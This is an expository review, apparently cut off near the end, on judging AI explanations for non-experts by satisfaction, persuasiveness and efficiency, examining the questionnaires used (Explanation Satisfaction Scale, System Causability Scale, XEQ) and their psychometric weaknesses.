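# Satisfaction, persuasiveness and efficiency as criteria for judging AI explanations given to non-experts

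## What the three criteria mean and where they come from

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them. An explanation interface is the part of a system that shows users, through text, graphics or dialogue, why the system gave an output. Researchers who test these interfaces on people without training in machine learning often judge them by satisfaction, persuasiveness and efficiency, which roughly mean whether people liked the explanation, whether it convinced them, and whether it saved them time.

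A medical example shows how the three criteria differ. Lei, He and Zeng (2024), in *What is the focus of XAI in UI design?*, built an online health assessment in which a chat agent explains why an AI has diagnosed coronary heart disease. The diagnosis was fictional, and participants only had to imagine the symptoms and abnormal readings. A real user who received this diagnosis would find the explanation satisfying if it was easy to use and pleasant enough to read. The explanation would be persuasive if she then thought the diagnosis was probably right, or if she booked an appointment with a cardiologist. It would be efficient if she understood the reasons, or decided what to do, sooner than she would have without it. The explanation could meet all three criteria even if the diagnosis was wrong and her chest pain came from a pulled muscle.

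### Forms of explanation and the people who read them

The same warning can be explained in quite different ways. Feature importance shows how much each input counted towards the output, for example that blood pressure counted a lot, age somewhat and chest pain less. A rule gives a condition that is enough to produce the result, such as high blood pressure together with pain on exertion. An example-based explanation shows the user similar past patients. A counterfactual describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output, for example that a normal cholesterol reading would have led to no warning. Free text, which a large language model can now write on demand, gives the reasons in ordinary sentences.

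A form of explanation can do well by one criterion and badly by another. In the loan-decision study *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), eleven participants described examples as easy, understandable and a fast way to compare applications. Six found counterfactuals helpful and easy to read, yet participants understood counterfactuals less well than feature-based explanations. One participant was satisfied with the explanation but not persuaded by it, calling it "very helpful but hard to trust".

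Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* that free-text explanations can over-persuade users without giving them any meaningful understanding. They worked on software that flags fake product reviews. Explanations in this area usually highlight the words that most influenced the classifier, but fake and genuine reviews share much of their vocabulary, so the highlighted words often reflect statistical regularities that mean little to a shopper. The researchers instead had a language model write explanations around cues that ten interviewees used themselves, such as experiential detail and a coherent story.

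Chromik (2021), in *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, applies the term "non-expert" to users who have no training in machine learning but rely on a system's predictions for their tasks. A cardiologist and her patient can both be non-experts in this sense, but the cardiologist can check the stated reasons against what she knows about hearts, and the patient mostly can't. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, excluded 18 papers because the participants lacked relevant knowledge for the task, as when people with no medical background judged breast cancer predictions. A patient's rating of an explanation as convincing is therefore different evidence from a cardiologist's, even when both give the same score.

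### Seven aims of explanation

The three criteria appear together in research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films, books or cameras. *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2012) lists seven aims that an explanation can serve. The right-hand column below applies each aim to the heart warning.

| Aim | Definition | Applied to the heart warning |
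|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain how the system works | The user sees which readings led to the diagnosis |
| Scrutability | Allow users to tell the system it is wrong | She can correct a mistyped reading |
| Trust | Increase users' confidence in the system | She has more faith in the symptom checker |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | She sees a doctor if she needs one |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | She accepts the diagnosis or follows the advice |
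| Efficiency | Help users make decisions faster | She settles sooner what to do |
| Satisfaction | Increase the ease of use or enjoyment | She finds the explanation easy or pleasant |

The phrase "try or buy" comes from shopping and fits a diagnosis badly. More importantly, the aims can conflict. Tintarev and Masthoff note that effectiveness may increase trust, while persuasiveness may decrease effectiveness, and they want designers to choose the main aims before building or testing anything.

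An explanation can even be effective without being transparent. Suppose a system recommends a film because people with similar tastes liked it, and the explanation reads "It is a funny comedy". That helps the user choose but doesn't reveal how the system picked the film. In a later lecture, *Whom are you Explaining to, and Why?*, Tintarev adds that explanations can be satisfying but not effective, which is the combination that matters most for user-experience scores.

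### Three levels of criteria for non-experts

Lei and colleagues wanted a shorter list of criteria that would suit non-experts. They gathered fifteen earlier sets and sorted the criteria they kept into three levels. Satisfaction is the only criterion at the universal level, as the baseline for any product that aims at a good user experience. Persuasiveness and efficiency belong to the level of an excellent explanation tool. Understandability and trust make up the level specific to explainable AI, because, they argue, users expect more transparency and reliability from an AI system than from an ordinary product.

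The definitions are short. Satisfaction is whether users "gain satisfaction during use", which is circular. Persuasiveness is whether users feel that the explanation is convincing, and efficiency is whether they feel they have gained speed in understanding. Understandability concerns how easy the content is for users to grasp, and trust concerns whether their trust in the AI grows because of the explanation. (When participants weighed the five against each other, trust and understandability came out on top.)

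Of the fifteen source lists, eight include satisfaction, three include persuasion and only one includes efficiency. That one is a 2007 list by Tintarev with essentially the same seven aims. The sorting into levels is also a matter of judgement and open to dispute, and Lei and colleagues themselves call their summary "lightweight". For instance, Tintarev and Masthoff treat trust as an aim of explanations for film recommendations, where nothing about it is specific to modern AI.

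A more serious problem is that the scheme omits effectiveness, the aim of helping users make good decisions, from all three levels, although two of the source lists include it. Lei and colleagues name "correct rate" among the standards that non-experts do not care about in practical use. They later conclude that users demand "correct" information, but by this they mean information that meets a user's specific needs. An interface could score perfectly on all five criteria even if every diagnosis it gave were wrong, because a heart diagnosis can fit a user's history closely and address her worries but still be false.

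### Satisfaction: usability and pleasure

For Lei and colleagues, satisfaction reflects both a system's usability and the user's "psychological pleasure". The international standard on usability, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), instead treats satisfaction as part of usability, which it defines as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Satisfaction is the extent to which the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using the system meet their needs and expectations. User experience is broader and includes all the perceptions and responses that result from using a system or anticipating its use.

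For ISO, then, satisfaction is only one component of usability. A user may be entirely satisfied and still have failed at what she came to do. Satisfaction also depends on expectations, so someone who expects little from a symptom checker is easily satisfied.

Hassenzahl's work on the pleasure half of the concept grew out of software tests at Siemens in the late 1990s, described in *A Personal Journey Through User Experience*. Users struggled, got stuck and asked for help, but in interviews afterwards they called the system "interesting" and even "engaging". In response, Hassenzahl and colleagues divided what users perceive into two qualities. Pragmatic quality, at first called ergonomic quality, concerns getting things done, and they measured it with word pairs such as simple–complex. Hedonic quality concerns stimulation and appeal, and they measured it with pairs such as interesting–boring.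 Both affect how people judge a product overall, so a single satisfaction score can rise because an explanation became clearer or because it became more attractive.

It can also be unclear what people are satisfied with. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of an AI that marks short interruptions of sleep, used a questionnaire that grew out of Hassenzahl's work. Out of a maximum of 3, participants gave an average of 2.06 for pragmatic quality, and 1.94 and 1.68 on the two hedonic scales. These scores are high, but participants were rating the web app that housed the AI. Such scores could easily reflect the quality of the app rather than the quality of the explanations.

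### Persuasiveness: conviction and action

"Persuasive" can describe what users think or what they do. Perceived persuasiveness is how convincing users say an explanation is, and behavioural persuasion is how far it changes what they choose, rate or accept. Lei and colleagues' definition uses the first sense. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022) uses the second, defining persuasiveness as raising the probability that users interact with the recommended items. The survey acknowledges that this serves sellers and content creators, and that persuasiveness in this sense does not depend on whether the explanation honestly reflects how the system works.

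People who are convinced by an explanation do not always act on it, and those who act are not always convinced. The user with the heart warning may find the reasons compelling and still put off seeing a doctor. She may also think the explanation poor and go anyway, because the words "heart disease" frightened her. A rating scale would record persuasion only in the first case, and a count of appointments would record it only in the second.

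A non-expert who finds an explanation convincing might believe that it accurately describes how the AI reached its result, or that the result is right. A question like "Was this explanation convincing?" does not separate the two.

### Efficiency: whose clock, and for what

Efficiency can mean the speed of understanding or the speed of deciding, and either can be felt or measured. Lei and colleagues ask about a feeling of faster understanding, while Tintarev and Masthoff write of faster decisions. Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*, define efficiency as the speed at which a user can perform a task. They class it under interaction, separately from the felt qualities of user experience such as satisfaction. Perceived efficiency is how much faster users feel they understand or decide because of an explanation.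 Decision time is the measured time between a stated starting point and the user's choice.

Actual and perceived speed can easily differ. An explanation takes time to read, so it may lengthen the whole interaction even if the user feels that the matter became clear at once. Having no explanation can also feel fast. *Less or More* (2025) compared ways of presenting very short explanations on ultra-small devices, and twenty participants praised the version without any explanation as easy and quick to use. One of them said, "It allowed me to react fastest", but only measured times could confirm this.

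ISO defines efficiency as the "resources used in relation to the results achieved", with time as one of several resources. This is stricter than the XAI definitions above, none of which includes results. Under ISO's definition, a user who reaches the wrong conclusion in ten seconds has not been efficient at all, because she has achieved nothing.

### Asking people and watching them

Much of this ambiguity arises because researchers collect evidence in two ways. In self-report measures, users give a judgement, usually on a numbered scale of agreement. Behavioural measures record what users do, such as what they pick, how often they accept the AI's output and how long they take. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles on user studies, describes a field that uses both rating scales and behavioural measures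 such as task time, accuracy and interaction patterns.

Asking users is the natural way to measure satisfaction, because satisfaction is a state of the user. Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues hold that it is up to users to decide whether they feel good about an interaction. For speed or changed choices, asking is a substitute for direct measurement, and users can be mistaken about both.

Behaviour needs interpretation too. Suppose a researcher counts how many recommendations people accept. Tintarev and Masthoff point out that such a count generally measures persuasiveness and not effectiveness, unless the users already know the items. Their own measure of effectiveness, which they take from Bilgic and Mooney, has three steps. The user rates an item on the strength of the explanation, then tries the item, then rates it again. The score is the difference:

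Rating1 − Rating2

If a user gives a film five stars after reading the explanation and three after watching it, the difference is 2, which means the explanation oversold the film. A difference near zero means the explanation gave her an accurate idea of what she would think of the film. Both ratings are still opinions, but about the film, so nobody has to judge the explanation itself.

Tintarev and Masthoff chose this design because the alternatives overlap with other criteria. Judgments made before users have tried the item may overlap with persuasiveness, and answers about whether the explanation helped may overlap with satisfaction. A user can watch a film and give the second rating in one evening, but checking a heart diagnosis takes medical tests, and most users of a symptom checker will be asked for their opinion of the explanation long before anyone knows whether the AI was right.

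### Explaining an output and justifying it

An explanation in the strict sense describes how an output arose, whereas a justification gives reasons to accept it. According to Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a justification explains why a decision is good but does not necessarily aim to describe how it was made. For example, "The model gave most weight to your blood pressure" is an explanation. "High blood pressure is a known risk factor for heart disease" is a justification, and it could be true even if the model had ignored blood pressure.

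The distinction goes back to expert systems, early AI programs that reasoned with hand-written rules. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) recount in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that many of these systems explained themselves by simply putting their rules into words. This proved inadequate, so developers moved on to justifications, which researchers argued led to better adoption. Mueller and colleagues add that too much justification is also a problem, because it can focus on persuasion at the expense of knowledge.

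An accurate account of how a model reached a result does not settle whether to believe the result, either. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) separates whether an explanation correctly reports what the model relies on from whether anyone may use the model's outputs as evidence about the world. The second judgment is supported by the model's accuracy in the population on which it has been validated. A list of influential readings shows the user with the heart warning what the model relied on, but to rely on the diagnosis, she would need something closer to a record of the model's accuracy.

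The distinction between persuasive and faithful explanations is hard to apply to free text from language models. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) observes that researchers often see such text as persuasive, meaning that it is geared toward plausibility more than toward a true description of the model. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the text is empty. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test in which an observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts what the model will output for a slightly changed question. A faithful explanation should make the predictions better. The study found that language models' explanations of their own answers do improve the predictions, which a rating of how convincing the text sounds could not have shown.

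### Goals or side effects

Researchers disagree about whether the three criteria are worth pursuing for their own sake. Naveed and colleagues treat the objectives of an explanation, including persuasiveness, as requirements that a designer can set and then test with users. A good argument for this is that even an accurate explanation doesn't help people who cannot bear to read it or do not believe it. Mueller and colleagues even hold that material only counts as an explanation if it has a good effect on particular people with particular knowledge and goals. A more convincing text can also protect a patient who has heart disease and would otherwise dismiss the warning. Lei and colleagues defend persuasiveness partly because it can move users towards better decisions.

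Opponents say this confuses the purposes of explanation. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) argues that XAI should make a model's mechanism more transparent and give people grounds for deciding whether to trust it, and that designers should not build explanations to compel trust. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) likewise notes that nudging users can conflict with effectiveness. Tintarev and Masthoff found a related conflict in their experiments, where explanations tailored to users' tastes led to worse decisions, though they may have pleased people more.

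Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, describes how a field could come to favor persuasive explanations over faithful ones without intending to deceive anyone. People understand and trust explanations more when they match their expectations, so if researchers score explanations by trust and comprehension, methods that match expectations will tend to score best. Journals publish those methods and other groups copy them. Eventually, explanations score well for agreeing with users' beliefs about the problem, even where those beliefs are wrong, and become less faithful to the model.

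Much of the disagreement concerns how often the AI is right and whether the user can tell. An explanation that makes people slightly more likely to accept every output helps them when the output is correct and harms them when it isn't, so its value depends on the system's accuracy and on how serious each kind of mistake is. Persuasion that worked only for correct outputs would be hard to object to, but a convincingness rating alone can't distinguish it from persuasion that works whether or not the output is correct.

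Satisfaction and speed are less contentious aims, since hardly anyone wants tedious explanations. The objection is that designers may sacrifice accuracy for them without noticing. Herman suggests two steps to make this loss visible. Designers would first produce the most faithful explanation they can, for instance a decision tree forty levels deep, and check it against the model without involving users. They would then cut the tree to ten levels so that a person can follow it, and test that version on people. Users still get the short tree, and designers can compare it with the long one to see how much accuracy they lost.

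## Questionnaires that ask users to rate explanations

Studies that report that users found an explanation satisfying or convincing usually base this on Likert items. These are statements, such as "The explanation was easy to follow", that people rate on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Researchers convert the answers to numbers, often 1 to 5, and add or average them. The resulting scores do not show whether the items measure either satisfaction or persuasion, or whether the people answering can distinguish between the two.

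### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, published the satisfaction questionnaire that many later studies borrow. They define satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the AI being explained, which is narrower than the everyday sense of the word.

The questionnaire has eight statements, each with five possible answers from "I disagree strongly" to "I agree strongly". Users say whether they understand from the explanation how the tool works, and whether they find the explanation satisfying, sufficiently detailed and complete. They then say whether it tells them how to use the tool, is useful to their goals, shows how accurate the tool is, and lets them judge when to trust the tool and when not to. Only the second statement could measure pleasure, and "satisfying" could just mean "adequate". A user who found the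 explanation dreary could honestly give it full marks. So could a user who was wrong about when to trust the tool, because the last statement measures only her belief that she can judge this.

To check the items, Hoffman and colleagues used the content validity ratio, which Lawshe introduced in 1975. Judges sort each item into "essential", "useful but not essential" or "not necessary". If *n* of *N* judges call the item essential, the ratio is

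(n − N/2) / (N/2)

With ten judges, eight votes for "essential" give (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6. Five votes give 0, and ten give 1.

Hoffman and colleagues counted "useful" votes together with "essential" ones, which is much more lenient than Lawshe's formula. If four of ten judges call an item essential and another four call it useful, it scores −0.2 by Lawshe's formula and 0.6 by theirs. Even so, the average ratio was only 0.43 among the judges with doctorates, below the recommended minimum of 0.50, and 0.60 among the computer scientists. A ratio of 0.43 means that more than a quarter of the votes were for "not necessary". The 35 judges were mostly researchers and engineers at a meeting sponsored by DARPA, the research agency of the US military, so the ratio shows at most that specialists approve of the wording, not how a patient or a shopper would read it.

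The other standard check is Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether people who score high on one item also score high on the rest. For *M* items,

α = M/(M − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

Suppose four users answer two items. Their scores are 1, 2, 4 and 5 on the first item and 2, 1, 5 and 4 on the second. Each item has a variance of 2.5. The totals are 3, 3, 9 and 9, with a variance of 9, so Cronbach's alpha is 2 × (1 − 5/9), or about 0.89. If their scores on the second item had been 4, 1, 5 and 2, the two items would be uncorrelated and alpha would be 0. Researchers commonly accept values above 0.7.

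A high alpha means that answers to the items are correlated, but not that the items measure what the questionnaire's title says. Eight items that all measured politeness towards the researcher would still produce a high alpha. Alpha also rises as a questionnaire gets longer, even if the added items are no better than the old ones.

Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86. (They also give an average correlation between items of 0.71, but eight items that correlate so strongly would normally produce an alpha of about 0.95, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.)

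Their remaining test was whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers rated texts on how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones find directions. Experts had written the good versions, and the researchers wrote the bad ones to be sparse and partly incorrect. The good texts averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. But eight items worth at most five points each can total only 40, so the volunteers presumably answered a longer draft, not the published questionnaire. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but ratings from eight people, comparing good texts with deliberately flawed ones, are weak evidence for that.

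### Causability, experience quality and usability

The System Causability Scale comes from *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019), which uses "causability" to mean how far an explanation gives a user causal understanding. The definition, as quoted in *How well can a large language model explain business processes* (2024), adds "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use", which echoes the ISO standard on usability. Although the definition includes satisfaction, none of the scale's ten statements is about enjoyment. One is that the data included all relevant known causal factors with enough precision, which a patient could only guess at. Others concern inconsistencies between explanations, the need for further references, and whether the user could change the level of detail.

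Researchers score the causability scale by adding up the ten answers and dividing by 50. *APOLLO* (2024), a study of AI-written warnings about phishing emails, describes the score as running from 0 to 1, though ten answers of "strongly disagree" still give 0.2. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), which used the scale with lay people, treats 0.68 as an average score. People often cite 68 out of 100 as the average on the older System Usability Scale. If the 0.68 came from there, it doesn't apply to the causability scale, because a user who ticks the middle box throughout gets 0.60 on the causability scale and 50 out of 100 on the usability scale.

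Holzinger and colleagues presented the System Causability Scale as a quick tool. They warned that the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" need not equal the step between any other two answers, so averages can mislead. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) criticizes the scale for aiming at brevity and not absolute validity. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) translated the scale into Italian and required each item to have a content validity ratio of at least 0.49. One of the ten items failed, and three more needed rewording.

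A newer instrument has had more testing. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, wanted to evaluate whole interactions, such as a conversation in which a rejected loan applicant asks several questions in turn. They pooled items from Hoffman's and Holzinger's questionnaires, added some on interaction, and gave 32 candidates to 13 specialists in explainable AI. Eighteen items survived, though all 13 specialists agreed on the relevance of only four of them. The items fall under four dimensions:

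- Learning is how far the experience develops knowledge or competence.
- Utility is what the experience contributes to completing the task.
- Fulfilment is how far it supports the goals of explanation.
- Engagement is the quality of the interaction between user and system.

A person's score is the average of their 18 answers on a 5-point scale. Fulfilment includes the statement "The experience was satisfying", whether the system answered all the user's questions, and whether the information showed that the AI performs well. Despite its name, it isn't about pleasure, and the item closest to pleasure in the original pool, "I like using the system for decision-making", is not in the final list.

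In the main test, 238 people played either a student with a course-recommendation chatbot or an applicant for welfare. Each watched a video of either a good version or one that the researchers had deliberately made worse. The good versions averaged 70.96 points out of 90 and the bad ones 57.97, so the scale does detect bad explanations. Wijekoon and colleagues put the gap at 1.76 standard deviations, but the p-value of their own t-test corresponds to roughly 0.8. The smaller figure also fits better with the accuracy of a statistical classifier that used the 18 answers to predict which version a person had seen. It was right only 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

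The questionnaire by Wijekoon and colleagues has excellent internal consistency, with an alpha of 0.956. When 35 students answered it again four weeks later, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.76. It is doubtful, however, whether its four dimensions are distinct. A factor analysis, which looks for the fewest underlying qualities that could explain the pattern of answers, found one dominant factor. The researchers keep the four dimensions because every item is strongly related to the dimension they had assigned it to. But that would also be true if all four dimensions measured a single general impression.

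Many studies add a general questionnaire from software testing. Brooke's System Usability Scale has ten statements, half of them negative, such as "I found the system unnecessarily complex". The User Experience Questionnaire has 26 pairs of opposite words, and users mark a point between the words in each pair. The table compares the five instruments on pleasure and speed.

| Instrument | Format | Closest item to pleasure | Closest item to speed |
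|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | 8 statements, 5 points | The explanation is satisfying | None |
| System Causability Scale | 10 statements, 5 points | None | Explanations came in a timely and efficient manner |
| XEQ scale | 18 statements, 5 points | The experience was satisfying | Explanations came in a timely and efficient manner |
| System Usability Scale | 10 statements, 5 points | I would like to use the system frequently | Most people would learn to use it quickly |
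| User Experience Questionnaire | 26 word pairs, 7 points | Annoying–enjoyable, unpleasant–pleasant | Slow–fast |

Only the last one measures pleasure directly, and its word pairs describe a product as a whole. Researchers who want to measure enjoyment of explanations tend to write their own items. The survey in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), for example, includes "I enjoyed the AI agent" and "I was satisfied with the AI agent's explanations". Its satisfaction score is the average of these two items and a third, so an enjoyable agent that explains badly could get the same score as a dull one that explains well.

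### One or two items for persuasion and speed

Measures of persuasiveness and efficiency have even fewer items. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2021), in *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations*, showed 170 people explanations for recommended hotels. They measured persuasiveness with one item, on whether the explanations were convincing, and satisfaction with another, on whether the user would enjoy a system that presented its recommendations this way. The satisfaction item is closer to pleasure than most of Hoffman's scale. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) measures "explanation usability" with a single item, on whether the explanations helped people choose among the recommended products or hotels. This could mean that they chose faster, chose better or just felt less lost.

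The causability and XEQ scales share an item on speed: "I received the explanations in a timely and efficient manner". Taken literally, it covers only delivery, so an explanation that appears instantly but takes ten minutes to grasp deserves full marks. Lay people in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* gave this item slightly over 3 out of 5, but it is hard to say what they were rating.

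When researchers only want to know whether somebody finds a text convincing, one direct statement may be as good as five paraphrases of it. But Cronbach's alpha needs at least two items, so readers of a single-item study cannot see how much of the score is noise.

*Can I Influence You?* (Thomas, Masthoff and Oren, 2019) presents a tested alternative for measuring perceived persuasiveness. Thomas and colleagues used factor analysis on 249 ratings of healthy-eating messages to decide which items belonged together in the scale, then checked the result on a further 573 ratings in email security. They made the scale for messages that try to change behaviour, like advice to eat more vegetables, and not for explanations of why an AI produced an output. The two overlap when a symptom checker urges someone to see a doctor. They overlap less when a bank explains why it has refused a loan, since the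 explanation can only persuade the applicant to accept the decision. Thomas and colleagues also found that the persuasiveness of different types of message depended on the subject. Anyone who uses the scale on AI explanations would need to validate it again for them. None of the instruments above includes a measure of perceived efficiency that has been tested even to this extent.

### Seven goals and fourteen statements

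All of this assumes that respondents distinguish between satisfaction, persuasiveness and efficiency. Balog and Radlinski (2020) tested this assumption in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, using the seven aims of explanation from research on recommender systems. People wrote all the explanations, so the results don't depend on the quirks of one algorithm.

First, 240 test subjects described the films they liked and disliked. Then 702 crowd workers recommended films to them. Each worker imagined a friend about to board a plane, chose from a pool of 20 films, and wrote a short explanation with one of the seven aims in mind. For persuasiveness, workers were told to try to convince the friend to watch the film. For efficiency, they were told to help the friend decide faster. Other workers then voted on the resulting 7,340 explanations to choose the best one for each subject and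 aim.

The test subjects then rated the winning explanations. They saw one film with one explanation in the item-wise design, and three films with three explanations, all written for the same aim, in the list-wise design. In both designs, they used 4-point scales to rate seven statements and, on a separate page, seven reversed statements. The statements below are slightly shortened, and each alpha is for a statement and its reversed version.

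| Aim | Statement: "This explanation..." | Reversed statement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | helps me determine how well I'll like the film | doesn't help me decide about it | 0.81 |
| Efficiency | helps me decide faster if I'll like the film | saves me no time | 0.83 |
| Persuasiveness | makes me want to watch the film | fails to make it appeal to me | 0.86 |
| Satisfaction | would make it easier to pick a recommendation | doesn't satisfy me | 0.81 |
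| Scrutability | would let me give feedback on how well it understood my tastes | would make it hard to correct the reasoning | 0.67 |
| Transparency | helps me understand the basis of the recommendation | fails to reveal the reasoning | 0.80 |
| Trust | helps me trust the recommendation | doesn't seem credible | 0.74 |

The alphas look good, but Balog and Radlinski calculated them after removing 29 raters who often gave contradictory answers to a statement and its reversed version. With those raters included, the alphas were about 0.07 lower.

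The final ratings came from 107 people. Of these, 84 completed the item-wise design, 88 completed the list-wise design, and 65 completed both. Each person rated explanations for three different aims, plus a neutral film description taken from a search engine. That left only about 30 ratings for each aim in each design.

In both designs, no group of explanations scored highest on the aim it was written for, although each should have if people can write for a particular aim and readers can recognise it. In the item-wise design, explanations written to persuade scored 2.86 out of 4 on persuasiveness, while those written to help the friend make a good decision scored 3.27. Explanations written for speed scored 2.98 on efficiency, while those written to be transparent scored 3.20. With so few ratings, neither gap was statistically significant. The neutral description, which was not tailored to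 anyone, scored about as well as the best explanations on most measures.

All seven measures were at least moderately correlated. Persuasiveness, trust, satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency were closely related to one another, especially effectiveness and efficiency, while transparency and scrutability were somewhat less closely related to the rest. Satisfaction was the best single predictor of the other six. Balog and Radlinski suggest that measuring satisfaction, scrutability and transparency may be enough for a fairly complete assessment, in which case persuasiveness and efficiency would not be scored separately.

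### Whether respondents can tell the criteria apart

The correlations among the seven ratings could have several causes. People may form one overall impression of an explanation and report it seven times. Some of the overlap is in the wording: the satisfaction statement is about how easy it is to pick a recommendation, which is very nearly efficiency, and the statements for effectiveness and efficiency are both about judging whether one will like the film. Good explanations may also be good in several ways at once. And, as Balog and Radlinski point out, a few hundred characters leave little room to be persuasive without also being informative.

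People's opinions of the films may also partly explain the correlations, since they rated explanations much higher when they liked the recommendation. But the correlations were about the same for films that people rated highly as for films they rated low, so liking the film probably doesn't fully explain them.

Respondents did distinguish between some criteria. In the item-wise design, they rated the neutral description 3.12 for persuasiveness and only 2.76 for transparency, as one would expect of a plot summary. The evidence that they distinguished persuasiveness from efficiency is weaker. Explanations written to persuade scored 0.19 points higher on persuasiveness than on efficiency, and explanations written for speed scored 0.25 points higher on efficiency than on persuasiveness. Both differences are in the expected direction, but each is based on only about 30 ratings and could be due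 to chance.

In the hotel study, the criteria only partly overlapped. Satisfaction and persuasiveness correlated at 0.45, and correlations among the five explanation items ranged from 0.40 to 0.64. Each was measured with a single item, so noise must have lowered these correlations. If each item had a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.64 would appear as 0.45. Even with a true correlation of 0.64, many people could be satisfied by an explanation that did not convince them.

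Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler also averaged their explanation items into one index of "explanation quality". Its alpha of 0.82 is well above the usual threshold, even though the index mixes a question about being convinced with one about enjoyment, so a high alpha doesn't show that items measure the same thing. The index also hid that interactive explanations clearly raised ratings of whether the information was sufficient for a decision, while their effect on persuasiveness was not significant.

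Ratings on different criteria don't always overlap. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* measured the clarity of explanations, satisfaction with the choice, difficulty of choosing and perceived impact on sustainability, with several items each. Each item was more closely related to its own group than to any other, and the groups passed a standard statistical test of distinctness. It probably helped that the questions were about different things. "I like the product/hotel I have chosen" is about the user's choice, whereas "The explanations were easy to understand" is about a text. Questions about satisfaction, persuasiveness and efficiency are usually all about the same text, which the user read a minute earlier.

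An item's label can be misleading. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated 30 scenarios, and overall satisfaction closely followed their ratings of feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust. The study's "understandability" item measured only whether people understood the phrasing, and was included mainly to filter out participants with poor English. In Hoffman's scale, understanding how the system works is the core of satisfaction, so comparing "understandability" across the two would be meaningless.

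Unless a study shows that its questionnaire items measure different things, it is safer to treat high scores for satisfaction, persuasiveness and efficiency on that questionnaire as evidence of one favourable impression than as three independent pieces of evidence.

### The satisfaction scale in the hands of novices

Two recent studies used the Explanation Satisfaction Scale outside the laboratory that produced it. In one, *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) gave it to 196 German speakers, from sceptical novices to computer science students. Participants judged AI systems that recognise handwritten digits. One group saw only accuracy percentages, while the other also saw a coloured map of the cases in which the system was uncertain, with example images.

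Satisfaction hardly differed between the groups. The gap was 0.11 points on a 5-point scale, and the data rule out a gap much above 0.3. Similar scores may mean that both explanations failed participants without a background in AI, which would make this a less useful negative result about the elaborate visualisation. Most of these participants did not know how such a system learns at all, and neither format made them comfortable. The first group was also rating "this explanation of how the machine learner works" after seeing a few percentages, which do not explain how it works.

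The wording of the last item had also changed. In the original, users rate whether the explanation lets them judge when to trust the tool and when not to. In the version that Newen and colleagues print, they rate whether it lets them know how trustworthy the learner is. (Participants read a German translation, so some of the shift may have come from translating the item back into English.) An explanation that declared the system trustworthy would do well on the new item but wouldn't help anyone notice when the system is wrong. Alpha was 0.746, which is acceptable though lower than Hoffman's 0.86, but it would not reveal a change of meaning like this one.

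Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, tested three kinds of explanation with ten novices and ten experts, in a program that lets people train models without writing code. The questionnaire items now referred to "the explanations" in the plural, so each answer rated several displays at once. "Useful to my goals" had also become useful for "the intended goals", which matters more than it may seem to, because a novice has to guess what the intended goals are, whereas she knows her own.

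Novices gave higher ratings than experts, but the difference was not statistically significant with 20 people (p = 0.082). Experts complained more about missing detail. This pattern is plausible and suggests a weakness in the scale, since the people least able to notice missing information are the most likely to call an explanation complete.

Two items, on usefulness and accuracy, received the top median score of 5. Abarca and colleagues report that novices found the explanations "accurate", but the statement on the form was that the explanations show how accurate the *model* is. Participants may have been remembering the model's results, which they had looked up in an earlier task. Agreeing with the statement is also different from finding the explanations accurate, and novices had little means of checking whether the explanations were accurate.

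### Language models as respondents

Because studies with human participants take time and money, some researchers now have a language model fill in the questionnaire. *ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that explains medical predictions, including heart disease, in different words for machine-learning engineers, medical experts and non-technical users. A language model then scored seven items from Hoffman's survey on behalf of each group, for 200 cases in each of two datasets. Explanations based on SHAP, which calculates feature importance, had the highest averages, 3.9 and 4.1 out of 5. Those based on Anchor, which produces rules, averaged 3.7 and 3.8.

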